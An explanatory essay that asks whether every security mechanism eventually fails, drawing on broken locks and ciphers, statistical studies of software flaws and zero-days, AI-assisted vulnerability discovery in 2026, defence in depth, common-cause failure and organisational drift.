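Sometimes an attacker finds a weakness in the design, as happened with the Chubb, Bramah and Day & Newell locks, MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE. All six fit the theorem, because each failed at something it was supposed to do, but they don't show that every design has such a weakness. Their ages when broken don't suggest a common lifespan either, since SIKE lasted five years and the Bramah padlock at least forty.

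In other cases the design holds, but attackers acquire enough computing power to overcome it. DES is the clearest example. RSA-129 is a mixed case, because better mathematics helped too. These cases are the strongest support for *eventual* failure, because growing computing power is a reason to expect the hazard to rise. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so if the cost of testing a key halves every two years, each extra bit adds two years of protection. DES fell in 1998. By that rule, a 128-bit key, which has 72 more bits, would fall 144 years later, in 2142.

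But costs can't keep halving forever. A conventional computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase one bit of information. At three degrees above absolute zero, just counting through all the values of a 256-bit key would use more energy than the sun gives off in 10²⁰ years. Designers can therefore choose a key long enough that no conventional computer will ever find it by trying every possibility. An attacker would need a flaw in the design, a quantum computer with a better method than any now known, or a way around the cipher.

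Attackers often find it easiest to go around a lock or cipher. The railway thieves and the Cornhill gang did this with locks. In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer did it with a cipher, recovering an AES key from a computer's disk encryption in 65 milliseconds by measuring how the encryption affected the processor's cache. The Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993, was meant to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to obtain the keys. A year later Matt Blaze found a way to use its encryption without giving the government that access. In all four cases the security failed even though the lock or cipher worked as its designers intended. These cases support the claim that security systems eventually fail, but not the claim that every mechanism does.

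Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher, is an example of the fourth outcome, retirement. Researchers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody published a practical attack on the full cipher before the government stopped approving it for new encryption. Skipjack might have failed if people had kept using it.

The mechanism itself failed in eight of these 13 cases. Attackers bypassed it in four, and users retired it unbroken in one. A break didn't always harm the people who relied on the mechanism. Researchers broke RSA-129 and SIKE while answering a challenge or testing a proposal.

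### What is missing from the record

Those 13 cases were included because they are famous, and mechanisms usually become famous by failing, so they aren't a random sample. In the table of ciphers, the five broken entries lasted 78 years in total, a rate of about 6% a year. Including the four unbroken entries raises the total to 217 years with the same five breaks, and the rate drops to about 2%. It would fall further with more survivors and rise with more forgotten failures, so neither figure is a good estimate of the hazard for ciphers in general.

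A fairer method is to choose a group of designs before anyone knows which will fail. One such group is the 69 proposals that NIST accepted in 2017 for the first round of its competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein found that by 2023 attacks had reduced the security of about half of them below the level NIST required. This very high failure rate is for new designs facing their first serious scrutiny. In the competition to choose AES, cryptographers soon found serious weaknesses in several of the 15 candidates, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of the five finalists chosen in 1999. These results suggest that the hazard falls as a design survives expert attack, though 27 years are too few to tell whether it falls fast enough for some designs to last forever.

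Unbroken mechanisms can also seem more secure than they are. Some, such as the quantum-resistant standards that NIST published in 2024, are too new to have been in much danger. Others are old, but few people have ever attacked them. The Bramah padlock was in the window for decades, but its only known testing before Hobbs arrived lasted a week. A private cipher that one company has used for 30 years may have been tested even less. It would make sense to give little weight to years of survival in which nobody capable was trying to break the mechanism.

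Yampolskiy and Spellchecker could also point out that some breaks never become public. Britain read messages encrypted with the German Enigma machine during the Second World War and kept this secret until the 1970s. Intelligence agencies can be well ahead of academic researchers. Rivest notes that three British government researchers invented public-key cryptography, including a version of RSA, before he and his colleagues did, but their agency only announced this in the 1990s. An agency that could break AES today would have good reasons to keep quiet, so the "No" beside AES in the table means only that nobody has announced a break.

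## Can every flaw in a piece of software be found and fixed?

Software flaws leave a better record than secret breaks of ciphers, because developers usually keep every old version of their code and can look up when a flaw first appeared. Software flaws are also far more numerous. AES fits on a few pages, but Windows 2000 had about 35 million lines of code, any of which might contain a mistake.

People often say that defenders have to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would each let an intruder in, and its developers have a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 100 is about 37%, so even these very careful developers will probably miss at least one.

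The saying exaggerates a little. A flaw that nobody ever finds does no harm, so defenders only have to fix each flaw before an attacker uses it. A single flaw may also not be enough for an attack to succeed, because designers can put more barriers behind the first.

### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson quantified the asymmetry between attackers and defenders. He imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours of testing. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

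A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours will together produce one bug every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But the figures he started from give smaller numbers:

Bugs Brian finds = 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000

Chance that he has found Paddy's bug = 1 − exp(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1%

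Anderson's results would be right if Brian tested for 100 million hours a year. Correcting them strengthens Anderson's argument. After ten years, Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has missed about nine of them despite doing 10,000 times as much testing. Brian would need 460 years to have a 99% chance of finding a given bug.

Paddy, the attacker, wins because there are so many bugs that two people searching separately rarely find the same one. Anderson concluded that even an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex, but he also considered whether defenders could avoid this. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy would need about 100 helpers to find one a year, but the chance that Brian, the defender, had found the same one would still be 1%. A single fix might remove thousands of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory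 errors. Or designers could make the security-critical part small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make applications harder to write. The seL4 kernel shows that complete checking is possible, though it is tiny compared with Windows.

The example's least realistic assumption is that all bugs are equally hard to find. If some are much easier to find than others, Paddy and Brian will both tend to find the easy ones first, so Brian will have fixed more of the bugs Paddy could have used.

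### Why testing has diminishing returns

Brady, Anderson and Ball considered bugs of different sizes in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, work first presented in 1996. The size of a bug, x, is the fraction of tests it causes to fail. If tests are random and developers fix every bug they see, a bug of size x survives t tests with probability e^(−xt). The failure rate of a program with one bug therefore falls exponentially. But a review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that the failure rate fell much more slowly, to roughly k/t after t tests, where k is a constant.

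The explanation is that different bugs matter at different times. After t tests, a bug of size x adds x·e^(−xt) to the expected failure rate. This is greatest when x = 1/t. Developers have probably already fixed any bug much larger than that, while a much smaller one hardly ever causes a failure. Now suppose that bugs come in all sizes, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 100 as between one in a million and one in 100,000. The number of bugs of about size x is then proportional to 1/x, and adding up their contributions gives

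E(t) = ∫ x · (k/x) · e^(−xt) dx = k/t

where the integral runs over all sizes from zero upwards.

The number of bugs removed grows only with the logarithm of t, the amount of testing, so each tenfold increase in testing removes about 2.3k bugs, where k is a constant. A team that has run a million tests must run nine million more to remove as many bugs as it did between its 100,000th test and its millionth.

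Brian does better in this model. Suppose the failure rates of the million bugs in Windows are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, from one failure in 100 hours to one in a trillion. Then k is about 43,000. Paddy can find about four bugs in 1,000 hours after Brian's first year of testing, but only 0.4 after ten years. When all the bugs were the same size, ten years of Brian's work reduced the number Paddy could find by only about a tenth.

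The same model can describe attacks. Suppose that after t years of searching by everyone, the yearly hazard that an attacker finds a usable flaw first is c/t, for some constant c. A program that is safe at year t₀ then remains safe until year T with probability

(t₀ / T)ᶜ

If c is 1, a program that has survived ten years has a 50% chance of reaching year 20 and a 25% chance of reaching year 40. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Failure is certain in the long run for any hazard that falls only like 1/t, but if c is 0.1, the chance of survival doesn't fall to 50% until year 10,240, so few owners would care that the program must eventually fail.

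Even this certainty depends on extending the formula beyond the cases for which Brady and colleagues derived it, where the number of tests is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. An unchanged program has a finite number of bugs. Once testing has gone well past the point where the rarest one would normally appear, the failure rate falls exponentially and the accumulated hazard levels off, so the program may never fail. Nobody could run enough random tests to reach that point for a large program, but someone reading the code can notice a rare bug without waiting for it to cause a failure.

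### Do old programs run out of flaws?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws made software much safer. His data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for a long time.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), thought his data on when flaws first appeared were unreliable. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code to find when each had entered it. They found that 87 of the vulnerabilities were already in the first version they studied.

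Reports of these 87 old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a split that seems to omit one report. The median time to discovery was 2.6 years, and the true figure must be higher because some old flaws were still undiscovered in 2005. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how software improves, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls like 1/t, much as Brady and colleagues would expect. The fitted model has the average gap between reports growing from about 20 days to about 42, and the rate would take another 14 years to halve again.

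Ozment and Schechter also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws. That number is hard to interpret because the expected number of finds in a logarithmic model grows without limit, so there is no total to take a percentage of. They also had no way to measure how hard people were looking, so the decline might be partly due to fewer people searching.

Developers introduced the other 53 flaws as they added or changed code. By the end of the study, people had reported 33 flaws per million lines in the code new to version 2.4, which included new encryption software, compared with 8.6 in the original code and none in the code new to version 2.8.

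In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the Firefox web browser from 2011. They collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox.

| Time from a flaw's first release to its patch | OpenBSD | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Half lasted longer than | 477 days | 308 days |
| A quarter lasted longer than | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
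| A tenth lasted longer than | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |

These estimates are cautious because, when a patch changed lines of different ages, Shi and colleagues dated the flaw from the newest, so many flaws were probably older. They found that the number of flaws per line of code generally fell in both programs. The actual decline may be smaller, since recent versions also contain flaws that nobody had found by 2020. In newly written code, the number of flaws per line rose and fell without a clear trend, and they concluded that today's developers "do not necessarily produce more secure code".

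So people do seem to be slowly depleting the flaws in old code, but new code adds more. If developers add *a* flaws a year and searchers remove a fraction *r* of the total each year, the total settles at about *a*/*r*. With 20 new flaws a year and 10% removed, that is about 200, however long the search goes on. If attackers keep searching too, their chance of finding a flaw first stays roughly constant each year, so they will eventually succeed. This is a much better argument for eventual failure than the list of examples from 2016, but it applies only while people keep changing the program.

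### How long do secret flaws last?

Public records leave out flaws that someone has found and kept secret. Anderson explained why an intelligence agency might keep a flaw secret. An American agency that reported a flaw in Windows would have protected 250 million Americans, but if it kept quiet, it could have used the flaw to spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and its staff would have got the credit.

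In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a rare study of secret software flaws, known as zero-days. According to Federal Times (2017), RAND had access to more than 200 of them from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still unknown to the public. The average time between private discovery and public disclosure was 6.9 years. Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a repost of RAND's summary, adds that a quarter stayed secret for less than 1.51 years and a quarter for more than 9.5. If each flaw had a constant risk of exposure of about 14% a year, the spread would be fairly similar. The Intercept (2017) reports that severe flaws didn't disappear any faster than minor ones, and that software upgrades made some flaws obsolete before anyone reported them.

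RAND also estimated how often two groups find the same flaw. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given stockpile of flaws after a year. This is more than Brian's 1%, but fixing the flaws you find still does little to disarm someone who has found others. If the rate stayed at 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about 44% of the stockpile within ten years. Herr, Ablon and colleagues pointed out in slides for a conference talk that such figures depend heavily on the period they cover.

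If secret flaws are typical of the ones that remain, RAND's figure implies that public searching would remove roughly 6% of the old flaws each year and halve their number in about 12 years. But people who build attack tools may prefer flaws that they expect to last, so the true rate could be higher. Brown, an executive at Exodus, which had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, told Motherboard that the zero-days he had seen lasted closer to one year on average and three at most.

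Flaws with short or unpredictable lifetimes are also a problem for attackers, whose tools stop working when the flaws disappear. A later RAND report estimated that maintaining at least five working cyber weapons for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. The range was wide partly because nobody knew how long the flaws would last.

### What AI systems have found

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It didn't release the model publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could search their own software first. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports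 that Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software.

Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, according to a technical report from Anthropic, and the oldest was 27. That one was in OpenBSD, so it must have entered the code around the time Ozment and Schechter's study begins. It survived more than two decades of searching in a system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Running a line doesn't reveal a flaw unless the test also supplies the unusual input that triggers it.

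By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which its model rated as serious. The larger number counts "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses that nobody has yet checked. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 were serious. The model therefore raised few false alarms, but it overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

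Anthropic's partners reported more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Shi and colleagues' records contain an average of about 180 Firefox flaws a year, though the two counts may be based on different definitions.

Fixing open-source software has been much slower. Openwall (2026), a security site with a public mailing list, preserves the totals Anthropic gave in May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

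| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Some of the reports in November were too recent for anyone to expect a patch, since the usual deadline is 90 days. But even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Maintainers may have fixed some of these flaws without announcing it, and some reports may have been wrong.

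The maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers. By Anthropic's account, several said they had very little spare capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports that others had produced with AI. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though an average over completed patches leaves out flaws still waiting to be fixed.

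Outsiders have been sceptical of some of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 202 fixes about five months after the project began, and calculated that 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Confirmed patches are the firmest evidence of improvement, and so far they are a small fraction of the headline totals.

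### Could defenders now find the rest?

The optimistic case starts from the fact that a program nobody changes has a finite number of flaws. Until recently, finding the rare ones took an enormous number of tests or scarce experts. An AI system that can read and reason about code avoids some of the slow 1/t decline, because it doesn't have to wait for a flaw to cause a failure. Developers can also search their code before release, when attackers may not have seen it. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos Preview will eventually let developers write much safer software and give defenders a lasting advantage.

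Slow patching may not be permanent either. In the first three weeks of a service that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used another of the company's models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was fast because the businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. AI could also help maintainers write and test patches, although someone would still need to check that they don't break anything.

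Developers can't tell when they have found the last flaw. Mozilla found fewer than a tenth as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model as it later found in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. The earlier model had probably missed most of the flaws, since two versions are unlikely to have added that many new ones. A later model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Brady and colleagues described the same problem with human testers in the 1990s. After a team had reached the point where it found few new bugs, another tester would quickly find several important ones.

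Attackers will get similar tools. Anthropic expects many companies to develop equally capable models soon. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders find flaws nine times as fast as attackers do. Attackers will find about ten of them first. If a new tool makes both sides ten times faster, attackers will still find about ten first, but in a tenth of the time. Defenders gain only if the tool helps them more than it helps attackers, or if they get to use it earlier. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders that earlier access.

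Faster searching also makes slow patching more dangerous. Suppose attackers have about a 1% chance each month of finding a particular flaw, and a patch reaches users three months after defenders find it. The chance that attackers find the flaw during those three months is about 3%. If attackers search ten times as fast and the patch still takes three months, the chance rises to about 26%. The patch would have to reach users in about nine days to bring the chance back to 3%, which would be difficult for many products. The later RAND report found that mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days.

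AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which could help or hurt defenders. VulnCheck noticed that some patches in Anthropic's records were older than Anthropic's reports, and that another group, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. RAND's figure of 5.7% may therefore be too low for flaws that AI can find. If the figure is higher, each patch is more likely to fix a flaw that an attacker already knew about, but each unpatched flaw is also more likely to be known to an attacker.

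Defenders are most likely to find every flaw in a small program that seldom changes, especially if they can search it again with each new tool. Firefox is much harder to search. During the years Shi and colleagues studied, Mozilla released a new version about every six weeks, so even a complete search would soon have been out of date.

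## How do engineers protect things when any barrier can fail?

Developers of a program as large as Firefox can't expect to find every flaw, so they also try to ensure that one flaw isn't enough for an attacker. In *The worst truism in information security*, the security engineer Alex Gaynor objected to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. The saying treats systems as either secure or insecure, and since no large system is free of vulnerabilities, it suggests that defenders have already lost. Gaynor wrote that skilled practitioners think more like economists, asking what an attack would cost, what skills it would take and how much the attacker would gain.

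Many of the defences he recommends remove no vulnerabilities. A browser can run each web page in a sandbox, a compartment that can't reach the user's files, so an attacker who takes over the page needs another flaw to get out. A website can store its passwords in scrambled form, which makes a stolen list less useful to a thief. Staff who monitor a network may catch an intruder. A single mistake can expose an intruder who has to stay unnoticed, so monitoring partly reverses the saying.

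This approach depends on good estimates. Gaynor warns that defenders who plan for amateurs will fare badly if Russian military intelligence attacks them, and that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass.

### How much do extra layers help?

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that an attacker must defeat all of them. A company might have a filter that blocks suspicious emails, a program that stops unknown software from running, and a firewall that stops stolen data from leaving. If each layer fails against 10% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, all three fail against one attack in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

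Now suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three layers at once, perhaps because the attacker has stolen the password of an administrator who controls them all. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several layers. Each layer still fails against 10% of attacks overall, so it must fail against about 8.2% of the others. The chance that all n layers fail is

c + (1 − c) × ((p − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

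where p is each layer's overall failure rate and c is the share of attacks that defeat every layer.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

With three layers, the common cause makes a complete failure about 20 times as likely. A fourth layer hardly helps, because the chance of complete failure can never fall below the 2% from the common cause. Halving the common cause to 1% would reduce the chance with three layers to about 1.07%, so the company would do better to give the three layers separate administrators than to buy another layer.

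Engineers have often overlooked causes that can disable a system and its backups together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry considered a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. Nobody had thought of volcanic ash, which clogged all four engines. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too big for it to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down too, and the rocket broke up.

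Volcanic ash can stop all four similar engines on an aircraft, but aircraft fly into it only by chance. An attacker searches for the one password that opens everything, so a common cause of failure that would rarely matter by accident can account for most successful attacks.

The table also covers only a single attack, and attackers can try again. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first of three independent layers, the attacker needs 1,000 attacks on average to get through. But an attacker who never has to beat the same layer twice needs only about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. The multiplication therefore greatly overstates the protection from layers that an attacker can defeat one at a time.

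Detection helps stop a patient attacker, who would otherwise be certain to get through all three layers. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 15%. If half of all failed attempts raise the alarm, it falls to about 0.6%.

### Do independently built layers fail independently?

One way to avoid common causes of failure is to have different people build each layer. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer, which is right as long as most versions don't fail on the same input.

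John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

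The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two possible angles between them, 0 and 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all turned up at both universities, so the students hadn't copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people tended to make mistakes in the same places.

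Voting is still useful. The programs failed an average of 702 times each in the million tests. The published counts imply that in a majority vote among three programs chosen at random, at least two would have failed together about 37 times, compared with about once if failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have made the system roughly 19 times as reliable as a single program, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected it to be more than 600 times as reliable.

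Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and other problems might give different results. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work.

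Even a much larger experiment couldn't settle the matter for the most critical systems. According to Downer, American aviation regulators want safety-critical parts to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a part for that long, so engineers test two parts for a shorter time and multiply their failure rates. This is valid only if the parts fail independently, and checking that would require the long test they wanted to avoid. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes this point about separately written programs and concludes that other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

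Cost used to discourage most developers from writing several versions. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. Ten versions from the same model may well contain the same mistakes, as the students' versions did, so it would be sensible to measure how often they fail together before trusting a vote.

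### Can a safety device make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make some systems more dangerous. He developed his "normal accident" theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee or understand in time and are so closely linked that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices add more parts and interactions, and they may encourage people to take risks.

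One of his examples, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, is the Fermi reactor in Michigan. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside it as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

Another group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), they found that these organisations put safety first, train constantly, learn from near misses, let the people closest to a problem act on it, and have plenty of redundancy, or backups for important parts and people. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, at least three people control the setting of the cables that stop a landing plane.

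The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some involving the safety measures themselves, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the optimists. In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. It had been monitoring the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken communications link. If the crash had destroyed the radar, the bomber would have caused the kind of loss of contact it was there to explain. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

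Dulac and colleagues think that both sides went too far. The optimists had studied fairly simple systems with plenty of slack, such as air traffic control, where controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow was right about redundancy in complicated systems, but he overlooked other ways to make them safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, give two plugs different shapes so that nobody can swap them, or remove connections that aren't needed. They can also prepare for an accident without predicting its cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

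Security software provides a recent example of Perrow's problem. To catch intruders, it often runs with deep access to the computer, so its own mistakes can be serious. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally released a faulty update to one of its products, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world.

Extra people can cause trouble too. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the American government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could backfire. His three reasons also apply to other kinds of extra layers.

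- **Common-mode error.** A new guard may be the weakness that defeats the rest. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with 100 guards has about a 10% chance of employing such a person, and one with 200 has about an 18% chance.
- **Social shirking.** Guards may pay less attention because they expect somebody else to notice a problem.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer may take risks that they would otherwise have avoided.

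Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three effects. Because a simulation depends on its assumptions, this shows that the effects are possible, not how common they are. In a comment on Sagan's article, Bunn (2004) agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as independent backups, and noted that the same applies wherever several people share responsibility for safety.

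By the same arithmetic, adding guards improves security if any one guard can stop a thief and a thief needs help from several. Banks use this when they require two employees to open a vault together. If one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, a pair chosen at random will both be corrupt about once in a million times, unless corrupt employees can arrange to work together.

### How do layers weaken without an attack?

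A layer that worked when engineers installed it may not be working ten years later, sometimes because people have switched it off. OpenBSD developers complained in slides for a talk that protections with an off switch eventually fall out of use. When a program stops working, users turn off the protection to get it running again, and they often turn off more than they need to. Böhme adds that companies often leave effective protections disabled because they slow software down.

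Other layers fail without anyone noticing. According to Downer, American regulators in 1995 criticised the Boeing 737's rudder controls, which had a main part and a spare. Because the spare was rarely used, it could break unnoticed, and the aircraft might then fly for a long time without a backup.

Suppose a building has three alarms, and each has a 5% chance of breaking silently in any year. If nobody tests them, each has a 40% chance of being broken after ten years, and the chance that all three are broken is about 6%. If a technician tests and repairs them every year, the chance that all three are broken never exceeds one in 8,000. Annual testing therefore helps much more than adding a fourth untested alarm.

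Working alarms can also become less effective if they go off too often. A network monitor might check 100,000 events a day, one of which is a real attack. If it raises a false alarm for one in every 1,000 harmless events, staff will see about 100 false alarms for each real one. After a few weeks, they may stop checking the alarms carefully.

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had first found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how they investigated each new case, decided that the damage was within a safe margin, and then treated such damage as normal. She called this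 the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the managers who approved the last launch, on an unusually cold morning, had not broken NASA's rules, which by then allowed a warning sign that would have caused alarm five years earlier.

Dulac and colleagues point out that the decision to launch rested partly on the belief that the spare ring would hold if the first one failed. But whatever made the first ring fail could also affect the spare, and both failed.

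Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why such drift is so common. Managers press workers to save money, and workers look for easier ways to work. Both pressures push an organisation towards the point where an accident would happen. Nobody can see exactly where that point is, so only a deliberate effort to maintain safety pushes back. Rasmussen thought defence in depth makes the problem worse in one respect. When someone skips a check, the other layers usually prevent any harm, so the shortcut appears safe. Several departments can each remove one layer without knowing that the others have done the same.

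He applied this to the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour, loaded the cargo and set the timetable had each made decisions that looked reasonable to them, but together those decisions left very little margin for a crew member's mistake.

Drift is one reason to expect an old system's hazard to rise even if attackers don't improve. An organisation can slow drift by testing its layers, counting how many it has lost, and asking whether anyone would have approved each exception at the start.

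### How long does a barrier have to hold?

A safe that can be broken into is still useful if it delays the burglar until somebody interrupts him. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they resist skilled testers with specified tools. The door of a TL-30 safe withstood common hand and power tools for 30 minutes, counting only the time when a tool was in use.

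Winn Schwartau, an American writer on security, applied this idea to computer networks in *Time Based Security* (1999). A system is protected if

P > D + R

where P is the time for which the barrier holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to respond and stop it.

Suppose a jeweller has a TL-30 safe. A sensor notices drilling, and an alarm company confirms the alarm within three minutes and calls the police, who arrive 15 minutes later. D + R is 18 minutes, which leaves 12 of the safe's 30 minutes to spare. Now suppose that burglars disable the sensor, and the only other check is a guard who walks past every hour. The safe still resists for 30 minutes and the police still need 15, so the guard must notice the burglary within its first 15 minutes. If the burglars start at a random moment, the chance of this is 25%. If they start just after the guard has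 left, the guard will return too late and the jeweller will lose everything in the safe.

The inequality explains why the jeweller might prefer a better alarm to a thicker door. To get the same protection from a stronger safe alone, she would need one that lasts 75 minutes, the hour between the guard's rounds plus the 15 minutes the police need. A guard who came every 15 minutes would protect her current safe just as well.

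Thieves are harder to delay on a computer. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy a 100-gigabyte customer database in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes about 22 hours. If the security team then needs four hours to notice the theft and cut the connection, the thief gets about 18% of the database instead of all of it.

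Testers can't time an attack through a flaw nobody knows about yet the way they can time drilling through steel. An attacker with a prepared zero-day may get past a software barrier in less than a second. For such cases, Schwartau advised treating P as zero and concentrating on reducing D + R, which is then how long the system is exposed.

### Planning for a breach

If a barrier may fail suddenly, its owner needs to notice quickly and limit the damage. Communications of the ACM's *How to Think About Security Failures* advises engineers to assume that any design will eventually fail, and to build systems that fail gracefully and make the failure obvious. It gives the example of one-time passwords, which completely solve the problem of stolen passwords because each works only once. But an intruder who has taken over a user's computer can wait until the user logs in, then use the open connection.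 If the network's owner assumes the login system is perfect, this attack will be harder to notice than ordinary password theft. An owner who also records what users do after they log in has a chance of catching it.

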